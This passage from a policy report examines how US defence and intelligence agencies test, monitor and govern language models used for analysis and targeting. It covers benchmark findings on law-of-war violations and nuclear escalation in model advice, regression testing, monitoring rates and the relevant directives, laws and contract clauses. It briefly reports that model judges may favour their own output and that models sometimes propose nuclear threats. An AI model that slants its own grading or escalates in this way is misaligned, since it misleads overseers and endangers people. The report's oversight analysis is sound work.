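| Llama-3.2-3B, a small model | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Across all models, 38 percent of the violations were uses of disproportionate force and 27 percent were attacks on protected sites. The models usually failed because they did not detect that a rule applied. This is a reason to have the software list protected places near a target instead of relying on a model to identify them.

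The ranking of the top models is less certain than their precise scores make it look, because Claude, GPT and DeepSeek were also the three judges, and Kumar cites research showing that models can favour their own output. The gap between large and small models is too wide for this bias to explain. Compression widened the gap further. When Li and colleagues stored the small Llama model at lower numerical precision to save memory, its score fell from 31.0 to 7.5 percent. Testing the full model therefore does not show how well the compressed version that a unit runs on a laptop will perform.

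The refusals also varied by region. All three commercial models refused scenarios drawn from the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any from the former Soviet Union, although the violence was comparable. A staff that tested its tool only on European cases would not discover these refusals until the tool was in use.

### Escalation in foreign-policy advice

A language model that drafts options for a commander may lean towards force or away from it. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study by CSIS and the company Scale AI, measured this with 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations. In half of them, the model advises a nuclear-armed state in a crisis whether to do nothing, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the state and the wording, and put each of the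 resulting 9,514 questions to eight models five times.

In the crisis scenarios, the share of responses in which a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE, from China's Baidu, to 23 percent for GLM, also Chinese. Almost all of these were threats, and each model chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of responses. The average combined rate of threats and use was 31 percent when the model advised North Korea and about 10 percent when it advised the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike raised the combined rate for three models, by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 each for GPT and GLM.

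These numbers describe tendencies rather than errors, because the scenarios have no correct answers and no human experts answered them for comparison. Differences in the advice given to different states may reflect those states' real doctrines. The models tested, which include GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, now have successors.

The finding on consistency matters more for oversight. All five runs gave the same answer to only 43 percent of the crisis questions. For 24 percent, a model gave a nuclear answer in some runs and a non-nuclear answer in others. If a model proposes a nuclear threat in one run out of five on average, a tester who asks once has an 80 percent chance of missing it, and a tester who asks five times has a 33 percent chance. A consistent model can still escalate, as Gemini was the most consistent model in these crises and also chose nuclear use most often.

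By contrast, an older test, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), found that models often gave Russia and China less escalatory advice than they gave the United States and Britain. It used earlier models, such as Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B, and covered more than nuclear crises. The two results can both be right, so an agency can't assume that a finding about bias in one model or kind of question applies to another. Jensen and colleagues advise testing each configured system separately, with its own instructions, documents and tools.

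### When the vendor changes the model

A model can change while its name stays the same. When Kumar generated the disaster reports, DeepSeek offered no label for a fixed version, so he could identify the version he tested only by the dates of the company's updates. Without a way to identify the version it tested, an agency cannot know whether its test still applies. It also cannot know this after its own staff rewrite the instructions, adjust the search or add a new kind of document.

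The standard response is a regression test, which runs the same cases on the old and new versions and looks for things that used to work. The average alone can mislead. In this example with 1,000 questions, the new version looks better, with 920 right answers against 900:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 870 | 30 |
| Old version wrong | 50 | 50 |

The new version gets 30 questions wrong that the old version got right. If these errors are spread across unrelated topics, the update is probably an improvement. If all 30 concern the dates of reports, the new version could make old intelligence look current, and the agency should keep using the old version for questions about dates until someone fixes the problem.

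Testers also have to distinguish real losses in performance from chance. FitzGerald and colleagues compared their adapted model with the original on six public tests at three settings and found one significant decline, in school arithmetic at the lowest setting. With 18 comparisons at the usual 5 percent threshold, chance alone would produce about one such result. They could have found out whether the decline was real by repeating that test with new questions.

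Detecting rare faults takes many test cases. If a tool makes no errors in 300 tests, its true error rate could still be as high as 1 percent, and ruling out a rate above 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 tests without an error. This calculation assumes that the test cases resemble the real work, so the agency should keep adding cases in which the tool failed in use to the test set.

Monitoring during use can catch problems that the tests miss. Suppose an office checks 100 randomly chosen outputs every week and normally finds five wrong. If it investigates whenever it finds ten or more, it will have one or two false alarms a year. If the error rate doubles, it has a 55 percent chance of noticing in the first week and an 80 percent chance within two. At ten minutes per output, the checks take about 17 hours a week, which is practical for a tool with thousands of users but not for every function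 that a single unit builds for itself.

### Thirty days from release to use

In January 2026, the Department of War (2026) published an AI strategy that leaves little time for such tests. It directed CDAO to arrange deliveries with vendors so that the latest models can be "deployed within 30 days of public release", and made this a primary criterion for buying models. GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* describes this as a mandate to deploy every such model in that time, but the strategy requires only that the department be able to do so. Kane and Chaudhry also attribute a one-month deadline to the June presidential memorandum on AI in national security, but the memorandum calls only for access "without delay".

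The strategy lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to remove, along with contracting and hiring rules. A new board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The strategy also requires measuring deployment speed, usage and effect on missions, but does not mention error rates.

Supporters of rapid deployment argue that waiting is also dangerous. The strategy describes military AI as a race and says the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It also says that new models are becoming more robust, so staff with old ones have worse tools, and that feedback from operators within days will improve the software faster than central planning. Under Secretary Emil Michael complained that the department had never used AI to its full potential, and he wanted its employees to have everything the companies had built.

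The argument has force when a new model is better. Suppose an agency produces 10,000 summaries a month, and a new model would cut the share with errors from 10 to 5 percent. Delaying the model for two weeks of testing would then result in 250 extra faulty summaries. But suppose one update in ten has a hidden flaw that raises the share to 20 percent, and that the test would find it. On average, testing prevents more errors than the delay causes if users would otherwise take more than about ten weeks to notice the flaw. Good monitoring therefore strengthens the case for deploying quickly, and an agency that doesn't monitor its tools has the most reason to test them first. The calculation counts all errors equally, which would be wrong for targeting, where one error can kill many people.

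Much of the necessary testing does fit into a month, if the agency has prepared for it.

| Test | Possible in 30 days? |
|---|---|
| Thousands of questions with automatic scoring | Yes, if the questions already exist |
| Comparison with the previous version | Yes, if the agency still has access to it |
| 3,000 outputs checked by people, at three minutes each | Yes, about a week for four people |
| Search and citations on the agency's own classified files | Probably, if security approval comes quickly |
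| Trial with analysts, planted errors and a deadline | A short one |
| Whether months of use make analysts careless or less skilled | No |
| Whether assessments turn out to be right | No |

The limit most affects tests of people. An agency could reduce the problem by releasing a new model in stages, first for searching and translation, then for drafting, and for target files only after a trial with reviewers. The strategy neither requires nor forbids this.

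### Who does the testing

The Pentagon has guides for testing language models but few public standards for what counts as passing. CDO Magazine (2024) reported that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) had engaged Scale AI to develop tests tailored to the department's uses, but it is unconfirmed which of the resulting tests the department applies today. In December 2024, CDAO published a toolkit for generative AI, which produces text or images. According to CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024), the toolkit guides project leaders through each stage of development, adds 33 tools for risks specific to generative AI, and begins with questions about whether generative AI suits the job.

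It builds on the wider *Responsible AI Toolkit* from Tradewinds, the department's marketplace for AI products, which describes the toolkit as a "self-evaluation resource". The toolkit marks certain points in a project as gates but leaves the measures and thresholds to each project, with guidance on benchmarks planned for later versions. This makes some sense, because a translation aid and a tool for target files need different limits. But it also means that a team under pressure to field a model within 30 days may set the standard its own product has to meet.

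An independent tester would not have that conflict. The Pentagon's independent tester is the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which checks whether equipment works in realistic conditions and reports to Congress. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior executive. It is unconfirmed whether the office has tested the language models in Maven. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes that the Defense Department run its own tests instead of relying on vendors, continue them after purchase, and measure how well people and AI work together.

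Other agencies have begun to do some of the testing. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a service, announced in July, that grades models on data their developers have not seen. The NSA has a key role in a voluntary government programme for testing models, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026), though the agency's deputy director did not name the companies taking part. If the NSA received models before their public release, testers could start before the 30 days began.

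The June memorandum gave the Pentagon, acting through the NSA's director, and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until October 3, 2026, to submit standard methods for testing national security AI across all of these agencies. Officials would then review the methods before publication "where appropriate", so they could remain secret. No public version is known to have appeared by early December, and it is unconfirmed whether the agencies met the deadline. The memorandum also calls for plans for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

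The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* argues that the value of the memorandum's demand for reliable and controllable AI depends on the means of verifying it, including independent evaluators, a test range and skilled staff. The memorandum's order for standard methods covers AI systems but does not mention the people who use them. If the methods follow that wording, an agency could comply fully without measuring how many of a tool's errors its analysts catch.

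## What directives and military doctrine require

The standard test methods that the White House ordered may leave out the people who use the software, but those people have duties under other rules. An analyst who puts a model's sentence into an assessment must meet the same standards as if she had written it herself, and a few newer rules apply only to AI. Commanders have fewer such rules because most American rules on AI in combat concern weapons, and a program that recommends a target is not a weapon.

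A rule's force depends on who issued it. A statute applies until Congress changes it, and a presidential memorandum applies until a president withdraws it. A directive binds the agencies or forces under the official who signed it, but they can often make exceptions. Doctrine is the least binding, since American commanders may depart from it when they judge that exceptional circumstances require it.

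### Rules for assessments

ICD 203, which supplies the fixed terms for probability, also sets nine tradecraft standards for finished intelligence.

| Standard | What it means for the warehouse paper |
|---|---|
| Describe the quality of the sources | Give the driver's C3 grade |
| Express and explain uncertainty | "A roughly even chance", with low confidence and the reason |
| Separate information from judgment | "Covered trailers", not "missile trailers" |
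| Analyse alternatives | Consider a pipe store and a planted story |
| Be relevant and address implications | Explain what missiles at the port would mean for the commander |
| Argue clearly and logically | Show how the evidence leads to the judgment |
| Explain changes from earlier judgments | Explain why "probably" has become "a roughly even chance" |
| Make accurate judgments | Be right, as far as the evidence allows |
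| Use visuals where they help | Mark the trailers on the satellite image |

ICD 203 has no exception for text drafted by software. If a model writes "very likely" and the agency publishes it, the judgment is the agency's. Each agency must also evaluate its own papers against the standards. An evaluator can easily see that a paper lacks a confidence level but is less likely to notice that a search missed the pipe merchant's record.

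A separate ODNI directive, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ICD 206), covers citations. The analyst must add a numbered endnote whenever she cites a source directly or a judgment depends on one. The endnote gives the report's producer, title, date, page and classification, and an identifier that lets readers retrieve it. It should cite the most original source available. For the claim about crates, that is the report of the driver's account, not the ally's report or a model's summary of either.

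Each source also needs a descriptor, a short account of factors that affect its quality, such as the source's access, motives and possible bias, the age of the information or the chance of deception. For intelligence reports, the descriptor must come from the report itself, and an analyst who changes it substantially must note and explain the change. If a model changes "fairly reliable" to "reliable" and the analyst leaves the change in without comment, she has probably broken the rule.

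A source summary statement describes the strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a group and which ones corroborate or contradict one another. For the warehouse, it might read: "This judgment rests mainly on one driver's account. The allied report depends on the same driver and does not corroborate it." The summary statement is the most natural place to warn readers about circular reporting, but ICD 206 requires only the endnotes; the statement is "strongly encouraged".

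ICD 206 covers only the types of papers that agencies have put on a central list, and only when they leave the agency that wrote them. Whether the list includes target folders is unconfirmed. A summary that an analyst reads on her own screen needs no citations under the directive. An agency can ask for an exemption for a whole type of paper. In a crisis or a fast military operation, it can also send out a paper without full sourcing if it reissues the paper with the sources within 30 days. In the 38-day campaign against Iran, the sources for an assessment from the first day could have arrived as late as about a week before the campaign ended.

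A model's output can count as a source, because ICD 206 defines "source" broadly enough to include a data record or a tweet. But the preference for the most original source usually means citing the material the model worked from. If a model's summary leads an analyst to a report, she cites the report, and her readers never learn that a model chose which reports she saw. If a model finds a pattern in thousands of image detections and no report mentions it, the model's output is the most original source for that pattern and should have its own endnote.

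The agency must also keep a record of any cited source that might disappear, usually for at least a year. One example in ICD 206 is the transcript of a chat session. The directive dates from 2015, so the example presumably refers to chats between people, but the rule also fits a cited conversation with a language model.

Intelligence Community Standard 206-01, issued in December 2024, requires analysts to cite AI-generated material. The standard covers publicly available information, commercially available information and open-source intelligence, so it applies more clearly to a chatbot's summary of news stories than to its summary of classified reports. Citations to a model's answers are harder to check than citations to reports, because the same question may produce a different answer the next time. To retrace an answer, a reader needs its text, the model's version, the prompt and the documents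 the model received.

### Rules for AI in the intelligence agencies

The broadest rules are in ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or ICD 505. Avril Haines signed it as Director of National Intelligence on January 17, 2025, three days before the Biden administration ended. The Trump administration kept it, with technical amendments. The directive gives each agency a chief AI officer and puts another in charge of AI policy for the whole intelligence community.

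Under ICD 505, staff remain responsible for any analysis, decision or outcome that draws on AI. They must also be able to review, challenge, reject or replace a model's findings "when appropriate". The directive doesn't specify when this is appropriate or how much time staff need to do it. If checking a claim takes three minutes, an analyst with ten minutes to review a 40-claim summary can check only three claims, even though she may reject any of them.

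Agencies must tell people who receive intelligence, for instance with a watermark, if AI produced or "substantially influenced" it. They can omit this notice for operational or security reasons, or to protect sources and methods. "Substantially" is undefined. The rule clearly covers a paper that a model drafted, but it may not cover one for which a model only ranked the reports, even though ranking can greatly affect an analyst's conclusions. On the earlier assumptions about the warehouse, an analyst who never saw the pipe merchant's record because the model ranked it low would put the chance of missiles at 67 percent instead of 50. A watermark on every paper wouldn't solve this, because readers would soon ignore it and it wouldn't show what the AI had done.

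Agencies must keep data traceable between a model's inputs and outputs "to the maximum extent practicable". They can link a sentence to a retrieved report, but tracing a sentence that the model wrote from its training is not practicable.

Classification rules can make a model's mistakes harder to catch. If a model could reveal classified data it has been exposed to, its output normally takes the highest classification of any of that data, though staff may apply a different marking if existing guidance supports it. A summary of a public business register could then be marked top secret, and an ally who would have spotted a mistake in it might never see it.

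Once the intelligence community's chief AI officer has chosen a central registry, each model must have an entry in it, though agencies can put particularly sensitive entries in separate registries. Agencies must periodically audit their own AI and test it for unexpected changes in performance, but they decide how often. An agency must give at least 30 days' notice of any expected change to its AI that could seriously harm another agency's work. This requirement is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's aim of deploying new models within 30 days of their release, since the DIA, the NGA and the NSA belong to both the Pentagon and the intelligence community.

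ICD 505 doesn't apply to tests of a product that an agency is thinking of buying, or to AI that a parent department supplies for non-intelligence work outside the intelligence networks. A DIA employee who drafts a travel request on GenAI.mil is therefore exempt, but she comes under the directive if she uses the same chatbot to summarise reporting on the port. Only the directive's risk-management rules apply to free public tools that staff use unmodified, lawfully and on the same terms as everyone else. Combatant commands are not on the statutory list of intelligence agencies, so it is doubtful that ICD 505 covers a targeting officer who uses Maven at Central Command.

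### What Memorandum 11 took away

The risk rules in ICD 505 come from National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden issued in October 2024 with a framework for managing the risks of AI. The uses the framework banned included sending out intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without a warning that told readers so, and using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained people. For other "high-impact" uses, the framework set minimum practices such as realistic testing, independent evaluation, monitoring and operator training.

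On June 5, 2026, the White House issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which "rescinds and replaces" Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance". The new memorandum states that previous administrations slowed the adoption of AI through "undue bureaucracy". It still requires AI to be reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for obeying the law and protecting civil liberties. The memorandum bans the use of AI for censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, but has no equivalent of the earlier bans on unlabelled AI analysis and untested casualty estimates.

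ICD 505 requires the intelligence community to have a risk-management framework that includes, at a minimum, the restrictions and practices of Memorandum 25. It also requires impact assessments consistent with that memorandum. How much of this remains in force depends on what counts as "associated guidance".

It seems unlikely that the whole of ICD 505 lapsed in June, although the broadest reading of the phrase would mean that it did. The directive draws its authority from the National Security Act, a 2023 intelligence law and an executive order, and a memorandum rescinding Memorandum 25 would not affect any of these. Memorandum 11 also orders agencies to update their existing policies, which would make little sense if those policies had already lapsed.

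On a narrower reading, only the Biden framework lapsed. The duties on accountability, notice, traceability, registration and audits then remain in force, because ICD 505 states them in full. The risk rules also remain in the directive, but they refer to restrictions and practices that no longer exist. The community's chief AI officer could have preserved those restrictions and practices by writing them into a separate framework, as ICD 505 allows. It is unconfirmed whether that happened, or whether such a framework would itself count as "associated guidance".

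The narrower reading still has practical consequences. Agencies could waive a minimum practice but had to report the waiver within three days. If there are no minimum practices, agencies have no waivers to report. The risk rules were also the only part of ICD 505 that applied to free public chatbots, so an analyst who uses one may now have almost no duties under the directive, although the rules on classified information still apply.

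New rules for governing AI in national security systems were supposed to fill the gap. Memorandum 11 gave the White House budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, 90 days to issue them. The rules were to match those for civilian agencies where appropriate, and a classified annex was due at the same time. It is unconfirmed whether the rules or the annex have been issued. Agencies have to update their own policies only after the new rules come out, and the memorandum sets no deadline for that first update. If the rules are late, ICD 505 can stay as it is indefinitely.

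The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum offers only "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. The administration argues that American forces can adopt AI quickly while keeping "rigorous oversight". Which of them is right depends largely on documents that are overdue, secret or both. Nobody outside the government can enforce the memorandum in court, because it expressly creates no legal rights against the United States.

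### Human judgment and weapons

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The latest version known to the public dates from January 2023. According to a Department of Defense summary, the directive's central requirement is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

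Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, quoted in *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), explains that the directive calls for broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A person does not have to steer the weapon or approve each shot. They could assess the area, decide to launch, and then leave the weapon to operate autonomously.

New autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for policy are among the three each time. The deputy secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need.

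The directive has limited application to software that only recommends targets. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that identify possible targets, point them out to an operator or rank the ones the operator has selected. But the directive applies to these functions as parts of a weapon system, and Maven is a separate program that sends information to many people and weapons. If a guided missile hits the warehouse, the directive covers the missile and the people who authorise and operate it, but it doesn't clearly cover the model that wrote "stores missiles" in the target file.

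Members of Congress also seem to read the directive as not covering planning software. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that a House committee wants to extend the directive to mission planning, which Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called a "big change".

Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. A Pentagon official told the news site NOTUS that, under Directive 3000.09, "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". But Sayler reads the directive as allowing the required human judgment to come well before the attack, with nobody in the loop when the weapon fires.

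Memorandum 11 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, 2026, to update the directive, and ordered annual reviews after that. No new version is known to have appeared by early December, so it is unknown whether the update will cover decision support. A 2023 law requires the Pentagon to brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, but the committees don't have to publish what they learn. Senator Ruben Gallego asked Defense Secretary Hegseth in a letter what the department was considering, but had received no answer when he spoke to NOTUS.

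Michael Horowitz, who helped run the nine-country experiment on automation bias, was in charge of updating the directive as a Pentagon official in 2022. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, he is not very worried about a new version, because he trusts the armed forces to want reliable weapons. He still thinks Congress could help by writing the central role of human decisions about force into law. His confidence seems more justified for weapons than for summaries, because errors in a summary are harder to notice than a missile missing its target in a trial.

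In 2020 the Pentagon also adopted five principles for AI in general: it should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The principles apply to software that recommends targets as well as to weapons, but they don't set a test that a system has to pass. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress. Officials acknowledged that the Pentagon's AI projects don't always closely follow its guidelines. The projects the office surveyed included weapons for recognising targets and for seeing through camouflage.

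### Joint targeting doctrine

Targeting doctrine applies to the warehouse file more directly than the weapons directive does. The 2016 and 2018 texts predate the use of language models in this work, but the steps they require depend on the target, not on who or what proposed it. A folder that a model drafted needs the same evidence as one an analyst wrote, and the same age limit applies to the underlying intelligence. An officer must still validate the target twice.

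The doctrine makes vetting by outside agencies optional and doesn't require a folder to record which sentences came from a model. An agency that votes on the warehouse may therefore not know that it is reviewing a summary of a summary. ICD 505's notice rule could help if the summary came from an intelligence agency, but probably not if the command's own staff produced it with Maven.

The doctrine that the Pentagon reportedly approved in April 2026 may have changed this. A larger role for AI in designating targets could mean that software searches for candidates, which then go through the existing checks, or that software takes over part of the checking. This distinction matters more than the size of the role, but public accounts don't make clear which is meant. Until the text is public, outsiders can't tell whether it requires staff to label machine-drafted evidence or to look at the original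 reports.

### What Congress has required and proposed

Congress makes most of its military AI law in the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly defence policy bill. The act for fiscal year 2026, which Lawfare dates to December 2025, requires a team led by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer to write a standard framework for assessing AI by June 1, 2027. The framework must cover performance, testing, documentation and compliance with ethical principles. The team then has until January 1, 2028, to assess the Pentagon's major AI systems.

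Basumallik and colleagues point out that Congress left the performance thresholds to the Pentagon. They also see a tension between the long timetable and how quickly companies release new models. The assessments are due 22 months after the first strikes on Iran, and Maven may have switched language models several times by then.

A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year. Maven easily qualifies. A targeting assistant that one unit builds for 40 officers may not, unless the Pentagon treats it as part of Maven. The number of users is a poor guide to risk, because a faulty tool can do more damage when 40 officers use it to select targets than when 10,000 people use it to format slides.

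The same act created a steering committee on advanced AI. Its report to Congress, due on January 31, 2027, must include safeguards that keep decisions under appropriate human control. But the act gives the committee no staff or budget of its own. By the end of June 2026, there was no public sign that the committee had been set up.

The act also requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days when it waives Directive 3000.09. The notice must be unclassified and give the reason for the waiver, the weapon it covers and how long it is expected to last. The bill text published by the Emerging Technology Observatory extends this to "any successor directive", so the duty would survive the update that Memorandum 11 ordered. Basumallik and colleagues propose a further notice whenever a waiver outlasts its expected end. But the rule does little for oversight of software like Maven, because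 the Pentagon needs no waiver to use a program that the directive doesn't cover, so Congress gets no notice.

The bills for 2027 would go further. The House Armed Services Committee's version would cover AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about force, including target development and the choice of weapons. The Pentagon would have to identify the people responsible for authorising, supervising and ending a use of force. It would have a year to revise its policy, compared with the 90 days in Memorandum 11. The committee also proposed a programme for reporting and fixing AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

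The Senate committee's version is more detailed, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Systems would have to let operators supervise and stop them, and would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would also collect reports of failures and near misses. The bill would ban using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but not for choosing nuclear targets. It relies on the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but, as NOTUS notes, doesn't describe what that judgment would involve.

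The requirement to record the logic would be hard to meet with a language model. Software can store the prompt, the retrieved reports, the model's version and its answer. But if an investigator asks the model why it ranked the warehouse third, it generates new text that may not describe how it produced the ranking. A record of the inputs would be more useful than that explanation, because investigators could rerun the case with one report removed and see whether the ranking changed.

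The Senate committee would have the Pentagon's independent test office check whether these systems work in realistic conditions. That office has already had its staff cut, and the Pentagon's latest budget request would reduce its funding by two-thirds. Unless Congress also restores the money, the office would have to test more systems with fewer people.

Clark supports such rules, arguing that human planning has built-in checks because many people with different expertise take part, while it is almost impossible to see how an AI reached the same decision. Bill Bender, a retired general and former Air Force chief information officer, also supports congressional oversight but worries that Congress will be slow to loosen restrictions as the tools improve. Basumallik and colleagues suggest letting detailed rules expire after one or two years, so that Congress must review them.

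It is unconfirmed whether Congress had passed a final defence act for 2027 by early December 2026, or which of these provisions it would contain. A separate bill covers the intelligence agencies. Gila Herald's *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill* reports that the Senate Intelligence Committee approved a version with provisions on transparency and accountability in the agencies' use of AI. The final form of that bill is also unconfirmed.

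### British and NATO rules

Australia's partners use three different policy wordings, all based on the same law of armed conflict, according to an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education website. The American wording is "appropriate levels of human judgment". British policy since 2022 has called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets. NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI, adopted in 2021, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility.

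All three depend on the word "appropriate", which lets governments agree on a text while expecting different things from their officers. In the warehouse example, one ally might require an officer to read the driver's report while another might accept reading the summary, and both could claim to have met their own standard.

The British and NATO rules cover decision support more clearly than Directive 3000.09 does, because they apply to military AI in general. The Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, published in November 2024, is a binding internal directive on making AI dependable. It makes named senior officers responsible for AI in their parts of the ministry and requires projects to assess ethical risks. A British tool that summarised reports for a targeting staff would therefore need such an assessment, even though it does not fire weapons. How the ministry has applied JSP 936 to its partnership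 with Palantir is unconfirmed.

NATO's six AI principles also include traceability, reliability and being able to understand a system, but they are political commitments, and members face no penalty for breaking them. Member states write and approve NATO's targeting doctrine together and can enter reservations, as the United States did over the definition of a target. In a NATO operation, officers from different countries may therefore have different duties to check what they see on the same Maven screen. Commanders can deal with this by agreeing on the checks before the operation starts.

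The Australian army has not yet published formal procedures, so the article on The Cove includes five drafts that units could use in the meantime. The drafts have no authority, but units can put them into practice immediately, which they cannot do with a term as vague as "appropriate".

### The main duties and their gaps

The table lists the main duties as they stood in early December 2026, as far as the public record shows.

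| Duty | Text | Binding force | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meet the analytic standards | ICD 203 | Binding on intelligence agencies | Evaluators see the paper, not what the search missed |
| Cite sources and describe their quality | ICD 206 | Binding, with exemptions and a 30-day delay in a crisis | The statement that would expose circular reporting is optional |
| Cite AI-generated material | Standard 206-01 | Binding for open-source material | Unclear for summaries of classified reports |
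| Tell recipients about AI's role | ICD 505: "produced or substantially influenced" | Binding unless secrecy or operations prevent it | "Substantially" has no definition |
| Stay accountable and able to reject output | ICD 505 | Binding on intelligence staff | No minimum time for checking |
| Trace, register and audit AI | ICD 505 | Binding, but tracing only as far as "practicable" | Agencies audit themselves |
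| Manage the risks of AI | ICD 505, referring to Memorandum 25 | Doubtful since June 2026 | The replacement policy is unconfirmed |
| Exercise human judgment over force | Directive 3000.09 | Binding, but the review of new weapons can be waived | Doesn't clearly cover software that recommends targets |
| Validate each target | Joint targeting doctrine | Authoritative, but commanders may depart from it | Vetting is optional, and the 2026 text is not public |
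| Assess major AI systems | 2026 defence act | Law | Not due until 2028, with no pass mark |
| Govern software that recommends targets | House bill for 2027 | None unless Congress enacts it | Final text unconfirmed |
| Assess the ethical risks of military AI | Britain's JSP 936 | Binding within the ministry | Use in targeting unconfirmed |
| Keep clear human responsibility | NATO's AI principles | Political commitment | No penalties, and national rules differ |

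## What contracts and procurement documents require

Directives and doctrine bind the analyst and the commander, but not the company that makes the model. If an agency wants the company to keep logs or report model updates, the contract has to require it. An agency that didn't buy the logs or the right to run its own tests may have to pay for them later or do without.

### How a contract can create oversight

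Seven kinds of clause would help an agency check a tool like the one that summarised the warehouse file.

| Clause | What it lets the agency do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy threshold | Reject a tool that gets too many claims wrong | It counts invented statements but not omissions, such as the pipe merchant |
| Source links | Go from the sentence about crates to the driver's report | The link opens a long report, not the passage |
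| Logs | See which reports the search found and which the model read | The company keeps the logs or soon deletes them |
| Notice of changes | Repeat its tests before a new version goes live | Only "material" changes count, and nobody has defined them |
| Testing rights | Plant errors and ask its own questions | The company sees the questions beforehand |
| Data rights | Take its files, corrections and test cases to another supplier | Only the company's software can read them |
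| Limits on use | Keep the tool to the jobs it has passed tests for | Nobody checks what staff use it for |

An accuracy threshold needs a sample size and a pass mark. Suppose an agency wants sources to fully support at least 95 percent of cited sentences. Its analysts check 400 random sentences, which takes 20 hours at three minutes each. If the pass mark is also 95 percent, a tool with a true rate of exactly 95 percent will fail nearly half the time by chance. With a pass mark of 93 percent, that tool will pass 97 percent of the time, and a tool with a true rate of 90 percent will pass only about 2 percent of the time.

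Few current tools would pass, judging by the citation tests described earlier. An agency could set a lower threshold for tools that only help analysts search, and keep the strict one for text that goes into target files.

It is unconfirmed whether the contracts for Maven's text tools or the CIA's AI coworkers contain any such threshold. Four public texts shape contracts of this kind. The first is a statute, 50 U.S.C. 3334m, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies*. The second is the intelligence agencies' interim guidance on buying models, which AGORA, an archive of AI policy, reproduces as *Common Intelligence Community Interim Guidance Regarding the Acquisition and Use* (2024). The other two are the White House's Memorandum 11 and the "any lawful use" clause from the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy.

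| Text | On sources | On error rates | On human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 U.S.C. 3334m | Suppliers must document their products | Performance objectives, "contractually enforced", but no figure | Nothing |
| Interim guidance | Output about Americans should be "traceable to the model and activity" | Nothing | Officials review the purchase, not the output |
| "Any lawful use" clause | Nothing | Nothing | Only what the law already requires |
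| Memorandum 11 | Nothing | AI must be "reliable", but no figure | Commanders stay accountable |

None of the four documents requires a maximum error rate, a minimum time for checking, or a link from each sentence to its source. An agency can still write these requirements into its own contracts.

### Models that intelligence agencies buy

The statute comes closest to requiring checks on accuracy. It gave the Director of National Intelligence until December 22, 2024, to set policies for the AI that agencies develop or buy. The policies must specify how agencies set performance objectives and enforce them in contracts, when they retrain or retire a model, and what documents an auditor receives. They must also set minimum documentation for products from outside suppliers, and ways to track which other systems changing a model would affect. If a target-nomination tool relied on another model's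 summaries, its users should learn when the agency replaced that model.

Congress added to the statute in December 2025, and the policies now apply "to the greatest extent possible" to publicly available models, including chatbots, that agencies host on classified systems. The intelligence community's chief AI officer must set testing standards in proportion to risk, as well as standards for secure environments where agencies can test a model before buying it. The law gives machine translation, object detection and object recognition as examples of uses to test for. It does not name summarising reports or drafting judgments, although its list could include them.

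Another provision, printed in PolicyRisk's notes to the statute, requires the intelligence community's chief information officer to supply model contract terms. These should settle who has rights to technical data, reduce dependence on proprietary information and favour products that work with other companies' software. An agency with such terms could move its document store and test cases to a new supplier if its language model performs poorly. But the terms are only "for consideration", the law sets no deadline for them, and it is unconfirmed whether they exist yet. Agencies must also track the performance of the AI they have bought. None of this applies to Central Command, which is not an intelligence agency.

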